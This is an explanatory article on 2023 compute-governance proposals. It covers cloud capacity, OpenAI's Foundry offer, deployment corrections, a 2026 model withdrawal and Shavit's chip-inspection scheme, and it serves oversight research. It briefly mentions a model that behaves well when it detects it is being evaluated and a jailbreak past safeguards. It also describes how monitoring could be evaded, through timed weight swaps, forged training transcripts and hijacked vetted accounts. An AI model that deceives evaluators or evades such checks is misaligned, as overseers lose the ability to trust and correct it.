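# Compute governance proposals of 2023: cloud capacity and hardware access as levers for AI oversight

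## What compute is and why it looked like a point of control

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models, along with the machines that supply it. Compute governance is the attempt to oversee AI by counting those machines, having cloud companies check who rents them, attaching legal duties to very large computing jobs, or preventing certain parties from obtaining the hardware. Tim Hwang drew attention to the idea in 2018, and it entered mainstream policy in 2023.

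Leading AI models have taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train since at least March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Chips were scarce. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waiting months or years for large orders. In October 2022 the United States had barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, which gave a working example of a government using hardware as a lever.

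### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for the arithmetic that neural networks need, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. AI chips descend from graphics processors (GPUs), which researchers adopted for AI work around 2010 to 2012. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick, performs about 10^15 (1,000 trillion) operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study whose researchers trained their own models on H100s, gives the peak as 989 trillion. Nvidia's product page lists 1,979 trillion for the same format, but that starred figure assumes a shortcut for skipping zeros that ordinary training does not use, so taking it at face value overstates a cluster's capacity by a factor of two.

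Training a large model takes thousands of chips working on one job. The chips exchange intermediate results throughout training, so developers connect them in a cluster with fast networking to keep them from sitting idle while they wait for data. Clusters this large are industrial installations. Sastry and colleagues cite a machine with 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud business announced. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, it draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling.

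To train a model, a computer runs example after example through the network, compares each output with the right answer, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs. One copy may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular product runs a great many copies, and Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between inference and research and development. The group also estimates that in 2024 experiments used most of the research and development share, and final training runs used the smaller part. A rule aimed at final training runs therefore covers a minority of a leading developer's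 compute use.

### Counting operations

Rules on compute use two different measures. Operations, abbreviated FLOP, are the total arithmetic in a job. Operations per second, or FLOP/s, are the speed of a chip or cluster. The two relate as distance does to speed, and a given total can come from many chips in a short time or from fewer chips over a longer one. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the conversion:

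operations = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

If 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second, their combined peak speed is 10^19 operations per second. Running for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent of that peak, they would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A single chip running at the same 40 per cent would need about 2,700 years to do the same work.

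Meta's largest Llama 3 model comes close to this example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10^25 operations on up to 16,000 H100s, running at 38 to 43 per cent of their peak speed. The same total can be calculated from the model's size and the amount of training text, without knowing the hardware. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Two are used to run the text forward through the network, and four to work backwards and compute the corrections. Meta trained 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion tokens, and multiplying those two numbers by six gives 3.8 × 10^25.

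The share of peak is the uncertain term in the hardware formula, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large distributed runs, but some projects fall outside that range. *Deep Ignorance* reports 56 per cent, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 per cent on Nvidia's newer B300 chips. In the worked example, those two values would give 4.8 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^25 operations from the same nominal capacity over the same hundred days.

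An outsider who knows only which chips a developer used and for how long can therefore calculate the most compute the developer could have used, but must guess the actual amount. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cloud companies could calculate this maximum from their billing records, which already show what hardware each customer had and for how long. The paper recommends estimating operations per second as well as total operations, because a customer could stay under a limit on the total at each provider by training one model in stages across several. Estimates made without such records are very uncertain. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-4, which rests on secondhand reporting, as speculative, meaning it could be off by a factor of about 30 in either direction.

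A legal limit on total operations applies to a training run however slowly the developer carries it out, while a limit on operations per second applies to the cluster, whether or not anyone trains a large model on it.

### From chip designer to customer

Very few firms operate at each stage of the supply chain. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design when Sastry and colleagues wrote. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it held about 90 per cent of the contract market for the finest production processes, and Samsung held the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. That technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer cannot quickly become a second supplier.

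The finished chips go mainly to a handful of buyers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes Nvidia's disclosure that its top four or five customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google has the largest holding, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three quarters of it to chips Google designed itself, which makes Google the only big owner that does not rely mainly on Nvidia. Ownership has therefore become more concentrated since the proposals of 2023, and joining these owners has become more expensive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud and internet companies in 2026 alone.

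Most of the best-known AI developers own little of the hardware they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory work mostly on their parent companies' chips, which those companies also use for other things. These categories overlap. Epoch AI notes that Meta has signed deals to rent cloud capacity on top of what it owns, and SpaceX now leases some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the top laboratories together probably used less than half.

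A company or government that wants AI capability can get it in three ways, and they leave very different traces.

An AI developer can buy chips and use them to train or run any model it likes. After the sale, nobody else routinely sees what the chips are doing.

An AI developer can rent chips, an arrangement that US rules call infrastructure as a service. The customer has nearly the same technical freedom as an owner for the length of the contract, but the hardware stays in the provider's building. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that such companies already collect customer identities, the type and number of chips in use, hours of use, power consumption and network traffic. They do not ordinarily look at the customer's code or data. A provider can usually tell that a customer has run ten thousand chips at full capacity for three months, but not what the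 model is learning.

Or it can pay for access to a hosted model. The customer sends text to a model that another company runs, and usually pays by the token. The operator decides which model to offer and can close the account, and the customer gets no general-purpose computing power with which to train a large model of its own. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider because the customer does not control the underlying hardware. A duty written for the rental of chips will therefore not automatically cover customers who only use a hosted model.

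### Four properties of compute

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and various universities, made the general case for using compute to govern AI, drawing on several of the 2023 proposals. They argued that the most capable models depend heavily on compute and that governments can regulate it.

The paper reports that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months in the era of deep learning, growing 350 million-fold in thirteen years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers spending more. They did so because performance improves with compute in a regular pattern, which researchers describe with "scaling laws". The paper acknowledges that training compute remains a rough proxy for what a model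 can do.

The second part rests on four properties, which they summarise as detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration.

A large cluster is hard to hide. It needs a building the size of several football fields, heavy cooling, permits and a grid connection. By one estimate, only around 140 data centres of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. Satellite images can reveal most such buildings but not what is inside them, and most large data centres hold ordinary servers with no special use for AI. An owner might also put a cluster underground, though nobody has yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. Satellite images can therefore give a regulator a site to visit, but the regulator relies on the owner's reports for the rest.

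Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. A chip running one user's job is also unavailable for another's. Data and algorithms are harder to contain, since a published paper or dataset can keep spreading at almost no cost after its authors withdraw it. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

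Compute can also be measured. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas there is no comparable unit for the talent of a research team. The arithmetic above qualifies this property more than the others. Capacity is easy to quantify, but the amount a particular run used depends on the share of peak performance the chips achieved, and by the paper's own account, methods for measuring training compute are not fully standardised.

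The concentrated supply chain strengthens the other three, because a government that wants records or restrictions needs the cooperation of only a few firms in a few countries. Building a secret factory for unregistered chips anywhere near the state of the art would be very difficult. But policy can erode this concentration. Critics of the 2022 export controls argued that cutting China off would speed up its own chipmaking, and pointed to the 7-nanometre chip that Huawei put in its phones in 2023. Others replied that China had been pursuing independence long before the controls.

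The paper compares the ingredients of AI on four criteria and rates compute high on all of them. It rates trained models much lower, particularly on detectability and quantifiability, and therefore argues that regulating the use of AI will not be enough for the gravest risks. Once someone has published or stolen a model's weights, copies can run on modest hardware without any regulator knowing where, whereas the original training run needed a cluster that was visible for months.

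Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison took a gloomier view in 2023, in a passage that Sastry and colleagues quote. They wrote that nuclear weapons were physical objects that inspectors could count, whereas AI is digital and its main advances occur in human minds. The four properties address this objection for training, because turning those advances into a frontier model still takes tens of thousands of chips, which can be counted. Kissinger and Allison are much closer to right about a finished model.

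### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for this lever, and they disagree among themselves about which of the resulting policies would be desirable.

Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI and on what scale. Governments could estimate this from public information about data centres, or require developers and cloud companies to report very large training runs. They could also keep an international register of chips, recording each transfer from factory to final owner. A more ambitious system would let a developer prove cryptographically what its chips had been used for without handing over its code. All of these measures create a store of commercially and militarily sensitive information, and according to the paper, the regulator holding it would become a prime target for espionage.

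Allocation means changing who gets compute. Governments already do this when they subsidise computing for academics, as the US does through the National AI Research Resource, and when they use export controls to deny chips to a rival. The paper also discusses more radical options, including a joint international laboratory modelled on CERN and a "compute reserve" that would buy up most leading chips and release them at a chosen pace. A reserve could slow the whole field down, but it would also raise prices, and the stored chips would lose value as better ones appeared. The paper calls allocation a blunt tool because it requires officials to know in advance which users will do good and which will do harm.

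Enforcement means stopping or punishing violations of a rule. Manufacturers could limit the speed at which a chip communicates beyond an approved group, so that nobody could assemble a very large cluster. They could also build in a licence that expires unless a regulator renews it, or require several parties to give cryptographic approval before a huge run can start, much as the locks on nuclear weapons require more than one person. The paper describes such devices as highly speculative, and a mechanism for switching chips off remotely would be dangerous if a hacker gained control of it. The paper proposes confining controls to industrial-scale AI hardware and exempting consumer chips as far as possible.

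Enforcement through a cloud company needs no new hardware. Heim and colleagues rate closing a customer's account as highly feasible, since providers control the machines and already close accounts for other reasons. Cutting off one dangerous model is harder because the provider would have to know which model the customer is running, and at present it could find that out only by looking at the customer's code or data.

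## Dedicated capacity: OpenAI's Foundry offer of February 2023

In February 2023 OpenAI privately offered large customers Foundry, a product that reserved computing capacity to run OpenAI's models for them alone. Customers would get exclusive use of the capacity for a fixed term but no copy of the model, and OpenAI would keep control of both the model and the chips. Foundry was a commercial product, not an oversight measure. But its contracts matter for compute governance because they give the supplier much of what the regulatory proposals of 2023 would have given cloud companies: the customer's name, a record of use and the power to end the service.

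### What OpenAI offered

Foundry became known through a leak on 21 February, when a developer named Travis Fischer posted screenshots of a product brief on Twitter. Torres (2023), in *OpenAI Launches New Developer Program Foundry*, dated the brief's last update to 17 February. OpenAI did not confirm the plans at the time, and Fischer said the company had deleted the documents from Google Docs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leak gives clue to GPT-4 performance*. The terms were probably genuine, though. OpenAI announced a very similar product eight days after the leak, and *OpenAI Gears Up for Business*, a summary of reporting by The Information, cites a letter to prospective customers with matching prices.

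The core of the offer was a "static allocation" of capacity. Developers normally reach OpenAI's models through an API, which lets their software send text to a model and receive an answer. Requests from many customers run on the same machines, so a burst of traffic from one can slow the others. A Foundry customer would have its allocation to itself and could decide how heavily to load it. Running more requests at once raises total output but makes each answer slower. A company with users waiting for answers would keep the load low, while one summarising a million documents overnight would increase it.

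Customers would also choose which snapshot of the model to use, a frozen version that stays the same when OpenAI releases an update. They could monitor their instances with the same tools and dashboards OpenAI used. OpenAI promised on-call engineers and 99.5 per cent uptime, which allows about three and a half hours of outage in a 30-day month. It also planned better options for fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a customer's own examples), with Foundry as the platform for running the resulting models.

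### The prices

The brief listed three models. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a lighter model of the kind behind ChatGPT. The other two were labeled "DV" without explanation and differed in context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The Decoder guessed that DV stood for Davinci, OpenAI's name for its largest earlier models, and that these were versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. It was right about GPT-4, since the letter to customers listed the same top price for the most powerful version of GPT-4.

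| Model | Per month, three-month term | Full year | Yearly price per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $26,000 | $264,000 | $22,000 |
| DV, 8,000 tokens of context | $78,000 | $792,000 | $66,000 |
| DV, 32,000 tokens of context | $156,000 | $1,584,000 | $132,000 |

For every model, a one-year commitment cost about 15 per cent less than twelve months at the three-month rate, which for GPT-3.5 Turbo would have been $312,000. The three models' prices were in an exact ratio of one to three to six. OpenAI may have charged by the amount of hardware each model occupied, though this is only a guess. The cheapest option, three months of the smallest model, cost $78,000.

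On 1 March OpenAI publicly offered dedicated capacity as "dedicated instances", for which developers pay by time period instead of by request. Its announcement, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, does not mention Foundry. According to OpenAI, an instance could make economic sense for customers using more than about 450 million tokens a day. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for business customers*, suggested Snap and Instacart as companies that might need that much.

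The leaked price and the announced threshold fit together closely. OpenAI charged $0.002 per 1,000 tokens on its shared machines:

450,000,000 tokens ÷ 1,000 × $0.002 = $900 a day, or $27,000 for 30 days

A customer at the threshold would therefore pay almost the same for shared service as for a $26,000 instance. The break-even point is about 433 million tokens a day, or about 362 million on the yearly term. An instance must have been able to process more than 450 million tokens a day, or nobody could have saved money by renting one. A commenter on the forum thread *OpenAI add gpt-3.5-turbo* drew the same inference from the $900 figure.

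### Capacity for running models and capacity for training them

An instance of this kind was tiny by the standards of AI training. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its predecessor, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights. If GPT-3.5 Turbo was the same size, processing 450 million tokens a day would take about 1.6 × 10^20 operations, at two operations per weight for each token. At that rate, a customer would need more than 170 years to reach 10^25 operations, the scale of a frontier training run. Two H100s running at peak speed could handle the daily load. Chips serving a model run well below their peak, so the real allocation was larger, but probably still only a handful of chips.

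Microsoft gave OpenAI dedicated training capacity by building a supercomputer in Iowa for its sole use. This was one of the bespoke systems that the trade publication DCD mentioned in its report on Foundry. As the customer, OpenAI could train new models of its own there, whereas a company that bought Foundry capacity could do no training beyond whatever fine-tuning OpenAI allowed.

In 2023, OpenAI therefore both rented computing power and rented out access to its finished models. A regulator looking for large training runs would have learned a great deal from Microsoft's records of OpenAI's use, but almost nothing from OpenAI's records of its own customers, which concern how people use a model after training.

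### What a supplier can see and stop

OpenAI's motives were commercial. It had hired its first head of sales in June 2022 and forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024. Salesforce and Kraftful, a product research startup, both bought Foundry-type server access. In the March announcement, OpenAI dropped its pre-launch review, crediting better automated monitoring, and moved from checking customers in advance towards monitoring what they did afterwards.

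Still, a supplier of reserved capacity learns a good deal about its customer. The customer has committed to paying at least $78,000, so the supplier is dealing with a named company that has a bank account. The supplier also measures use in order to run the service, and when the contract ends it can decline to renew or ask for new terms. None of this requires a law, although Smith (2023), in *Governing AI*, proposed on Microsoft's behalf that for sensitive uses the company dealing directly with a customer should have a duty to know who that customer is.

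A company renting out raw chips has a similar contract but, as Heim and colleagues found, a much poorer view.

| | Supplier of a hosted model | Supplier of raw chips |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Knows the company that pays, but often not that company's users | The same |
| Model | Chooses which models to offer | Does not ordinarily know what is running |
| Content | Can scan prompts and answers, within its privacy terms | Does not ordinarily look at code or data |
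| Amount of use | Counts requests and tokens | Counts chips, hours, power and network traffic |
| Partial limits | Can block a topic, cap requests, remove a feature or substitute a weaker model | Can reduce the number of chips |
| Full stop | Can withdraw the model, leaving the customer without a copy | Can close the account, but the customer may run its own copy elsewhere |

The last row matters most because a customer whose host withdraws a model can take only its own prompts and data to another supplier. A customer that rents raw chips and has backed up its weights can resume work wherever it finds capacity, so one cloud company's refusal is effective only if other companies refuse too.

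The host's information is also incomplete. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that paying users are easy to identify, while the users of a customer's own application may not be. For example, Snap built its chatbot My AI on OpenAI's model. OpenAI could identify Snap, but only Snap could identify a subscriber who sent an abusive message. The data a host can read also depends on what it has agreed to keep. In March 2023, OpenAI stored API data for 30 days by default and offered stricter terms to customers that needed them.

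Some of Foundry's selling points would have made intervention harder. A customer who pins a snapshot keeps using it after the supplier has fixed a dangerous flaw in a newer version, unless the contract lets the supplier force the change. A supplier that guarantees 99.5 per cent uptime can take a model down as a precaution for less than four hours a month before it breaches the guarantee. A year's commitment gives the supplier a date for review, but it also gives the customer a claim to service. The published terms do not show how OpenAI meant to handle these conflicts. O'Brien and colleagues recommend settling them in advance by writing the right to restrict or withdraw a model into the contract and requiring customers in critical sectors to keep a fallback.

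### Inference compute as a means of response

O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the fullest early account of what a host could do with these powers. They began by noting that testing before release will miss some dangers, because tests cover only a fraction of possible uses, some harms take time to develop, and a deceptive model might behave well when it detects that it is being evaluated. Users can also make a released model more capable by connecting it to tools or building it into an agent that works through a task step by step. A developer therefore needs ways to pull back a model already in use, and the paper calls these deployment corrections.

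It sorts them into five kinds. A developer can restrict particular users, by blocking some or admitting only those on an approved list. It can limit how often people use the model, through caps on prompts, end users or applications. It can remove capabilities, for example by filtering out malware or shortening the context. It can forbid certain uses or cut the model's connection to other software. Or it can shut the model down, which ranges from taking it off the market to destroying it.

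Caps on frequency are the most direct way to use inference compute as a lever, since they limit how much each person can run the model. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case. A company raises the number of prompts that customers may submit per hour, and agents that used to stall after a few minutes become practical. Journalists find people using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and spends several months tracing the culprits before lifting the cap again. It does not have to withdraw the model, because the danger came from running it continuously and at scale.

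A cap does much less to prevent harms that need only one good answer. For example, someone looking for a way to make a pathogen more dangerous may get it in a few prompts. The paper recommends output filters for such cases and frequency limits for harms that grow with volume, such as mass-produced misinformation.

The paper's appendix extends the idea from model developers to cloud companies, drawing heavily on unpublished work by Lennart Heim, the first author of the cloud study above. Most large deployments run on clusters that cloud companies own, because large models need more memory than a single chip has and data centres usually supply computing power most cheaply. A cloud company could therefore report how much AI computing each customer uses, check the identity of customers above some size, and take calls from law enforcement through a dedicated line. It could also ask customers to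 register models they run at large scale. After an incident, it could help establish who had rented the machines, and could switch off the model.

The paper suggests checking, for example, a new customer that rents more than 1,000 chips for three months. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of peak for that long would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of 10^25. A buyer of a single Foundry instance would have fallen far short of that scale. The size check would catch a company running an unknown model for a very large number of users, or training a fairly big one, but it would miss a small group using a powerful model hosted by somebody else, a group that only the host could notice.

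The cloud company matters more when someone has published or stolen the model's weights, because there is then no host to contact. O'Brien and colleagues say that most of their restrictions are unenforceable against open models. A cloud company could still find the machines running a harmful copy and turn them off, much as authorities shut down the servers behind an anonymous website that sells drugs. This works for copies running at scale in commercial data centres, but not against someone with enough hardware of their own. The paper says that tracing an incident to the right cloud company and checking what a hosted model is both still need work.

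Developers' reluctance to withdraw a model may be the harder obstacle. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016 and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, before other businesses had come to depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would hesitate if a shutdown would break their customers' products and send those customers to a less cautious competitor. Reserved capacity makes this incentive worse, because the customers with the most computing power also pay up to $1.584 million a year. A follow-up paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), argues that developers should set thresholds for action in advance and keep continuous logs, which would leave less to decide during a crisis.

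### A withdrawal in practice

On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a US government export control directive concerning two models it had just released. Claude Fable 5 was its strongest model for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed for a small group of approved partners. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers.

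Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not identify the people the order covered. It had no way to apply a nationality rule at the time, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*. Knowing which company paid the bill did not help, because the order was about individual people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls for assessing users' nationality.

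Anthropic also disputed the reason for the order. It understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It said the jailbreak exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without one. The company supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported on 27 June that the company was restoring Mythos to selected organisations.

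The episode shows that a host can withdraw a model from users worldwide within hours, which nobody can do with published weights. It does not show whether companies would do so on their own initiative. Anthropic acted under a legal order, kept its other models available as a fallback, and objected to the standard the government had applied.

### Reserved capacity and vetted access in 2026

OpenAI's Foundry did not last as a product name. By 2026 "Foundry" was better known from Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building with AI models, though the shared name is not evidence that one product grew out of the other. Selling dedicated capacity has become ordinary. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists "provisioned" capacity beside pay-as-you-go service, with discounts for monthly and annual reservations. The customer now reserves throughput, the rate at which the service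 can process its tokens, and can choose worldwide processing, processing within the EU or the US, or a single region. Customers who can wait up to 24 hours get half off the worldwide rate for batches of work. The supplier cannot determine from a customer's choice of option alone whether that customer should have a particular capability.

Companies have started to decide that question separately for their most dangerous capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to selected cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. By early June the group had grown to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Access to the current version, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented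 on 9 November, is still split. Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Access to Foundry depended on how much capacity a customer could afford, whereas Anthropic charges everyone the same and decides access by who customers are and what they intend to do. An approved security researcher with a small budget can therefore use capabilities that a much richer company cannot buy without approval.

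The separation depends on being able to read the traffic. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests. If one flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answered instead and the user was told. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that this affected under 5 per cent of sessions and that some blocked requests would be harmless. Anthropic also made 30-day retention compulsory for all traffic on models of this class, including traffic through other companies' platforms, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. OpenAI's customers in 2023 could negotiate for less retention, whereas Anthropic's business customers had to give up some privacy to use the stronger model.

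In October Anthropic replaced its earlier schemes for security professionals with three tiers of access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, lists the conditions. Higher tiers remove more blocks and require more proof of identity and stronger security. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware, but only organisations can get the tier for simulated attacks. By 15 December 2026, members of the lowest tier must also adopt phishing-resistant login and stop using API keys, the reusable passwords that software sends to the service.

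That last requirement addresses a weakness that O'Brien and colleagues had foreseen. In another of their hypothetical cases, a company under attack considers limiting its model to approved customers, but shuts it down for everyone because the attackers could break into any one of those customers' accounts.

Biology has a similar programme. R&D World described it at the time of Mythos 5.1 as invitation-only, limited to selected US organisations and developed with the US government. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, the developer Liu reports having enrolled in OpenAI's scheme. These programmes are company policy, and each company sets its own conditions, although Anthropic has planned its expansion of Mythos in consultation with the US government. A customer rejected by one company can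 apply to another, or rent chips and run an open model without such checks.

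## Monitoring chips: Shavit's inspection scheme of March 2023

A company or government that owns its chips has no supplier watching over it, unlike the customer of a hosted model. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed a way to inspect such owners in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Under his scheme, inspectors could discover that someone had used a large number of AI chips for a training run that broke an agreed rule, without seeing the model, the data or the code. The title refers to a language model that DeepMind had presented the year before.

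A cluster training a dangerous model looks the same from the outside as one training a useful model, because both use the same chips and differ only in code and data. Shavit compares this with uranium enrichment, in which the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites so that countries can run reactors without their rivals having to assume they are building weapons. Shavit worried that governments without a similar way to check chips would block chip exports, as the United States had begun to do with China five months earlier.

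The agreed rule could be a limit on total operations, a ban on certain training data, or a requirement to get approval before a model exceeds a certain test score. A national regulator could do the inspecting, or a group of countries could inspect one another. Shavit assumes that an owner will cheat whenever it can do so while appearing honest, and that it may have help from a state's hackers.

Under the scheme, chips would save traces of their work, owners would keep records that explain the traces, and governments would track every chip from the factory onwards. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips.

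### Snapshots of the weights

A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so training software splits them across many chips, and each chip's piece changes with every training step. Under Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its low-level control software) would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy its piece of the weights to the owner's storage. In the paper's example, this happens to each chip once every ten days on average.

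The firmware would also compute a hash of the copy, which is a short string calculated from the file. Anyone who has the file can recalculate the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it, and changing one number in the file changes the hash. The firmware would store the hash in memory that only it can write to, or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The weights stay secret, but the owner cannot later pretend that the chip held something else.

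Snapshots have to be taken at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. They also have to be rare, because chips in a cluster work in step and pausing one can leave thousands of others idle.

The scheme depends on chips accepting only firmware approved by the manufacturer, and on the manufacturer approving only versions with the logging function. Shavit points out that Nvidia had already used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

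### Training records and the problem of forgery

Inspectors can learn nothing from a hash alone, so the owner would keep a "training transcript" of every run, containing the settings and random seed, the training data in the order of use, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. For each hash that inspectors find, the owner would have to produce the transcript of the run that led to those weights. Each hashed piece of the weights contains millions or billions of numbers, so an unrelated run would practically never arrive at the same values. An owner who had secretly trained a forbidden model would have to either reveal the run or forge a different history for it.

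Detecting forgeries is the hardest technical problem in the scheme. Inspectors cannot repeat every training run in full, because that would take as much computing as the original runs. Shavit builds on "proof of learning", a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021. The checker picks a few stretches between saved copies of the weights, repeats the training for those stretches, and compares the results. The results never match perfectly, because small hardware differences accumulate, so the checker has to accept anything close enough. Other researchers soon constructed false training histories that passed this check.

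Jia and colleagues had designed their method for disputes over who owns a model, in which the forger has never seen the original training history. In Shavit's setting, the forger carried out the original training and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training run. Shavit formally defines a stricter requirement for this setting, called "proof of training transcript". The check must accept nearly every genuine transcript and finish within some time J. Producing a substantially different transcript that reliably passes must take at least some time F. A good method would make J small and F enormous. Shavit had no such method and left finding one to later research.

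The paper offers some ways to make forgery harder. Owners could be required to generate the starting weights from a known random number generator, which would stop them from presenting one long run as several short ones. They could also commit to their data and settings before training starts, when nobody can yet know what a snapshot will contain. This does not suit forms of reinforcement learning in which the model produces its own data during training. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger would not know all the tests a false transcript must pass.

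To protect trade secrets, the checks would take place on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The owner would first hand over only hashes of the transcript. Later it would load the actual data into the cluster, which would check that the data match the hashes and report whether the run followed the rules. Owners would have to pause their chips and store the transcripts, in which one copy of the weights can take up terabytes. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

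### A register of every chip

An owner could avoid inspection by training on chips the inspectors do not know about. Shavit therefore proposed a directory listing the owner of every AI chip, run by an international consortium because no single country controls the whole supply chain.

The consortium would start tracking chips at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, as efficient AI chips require, and orders for lithography machines would reveal a new plant. Monitors would count the silicon wafers leaving each plant and follow them to the firms that cut and package them. The last holder would be responsible for any missing wafers. Once a chip reached its buyer, the consortium would record its permanent serial number and owner in the directory, and owners would report resales and breakages.

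The inspections would also check the directory's accuracy. If an owner cannot produce a chip whose serial number inspectors request, the inspectors know that the chip has moved. Shavit would exempt the small share of data-centre chips that individuals buy.

### How many chips to inspect

An inspector would visit the data centre, or the owner would send the server to a neutral site with sensitive storage removed. The inspector would then check the serial number, read the saved hashes and look for signs of tampering. Remote reporting would be cheaper and might deter most owners. But Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its built-in protections, and relies on the physical traces that tampering usually leaves.

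One chip with an incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a run, so inspectors do not have to examine them all. The paper gives the number they need:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (Tm ÷ T)

where q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × [1 − e^(−f × Tm)]

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the desired probability of catching the run.
- q is the probability that one randomly chosen chip provides evidence of it.
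- H is the size of the run in operations.
- a is the number of operations one chip can perform per day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the owner holds.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days.

The first bracket in q is the share of the owner's chips that took part, since a run of H operations needs at least H ÷ (a × T) chips to finish in T days. The second is the probability that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. If each inspection finds evidence with probability q, s inspections all miss it with probability (1 − q) to the power s. The formula gives the s at which that probability falls to 1 − p.

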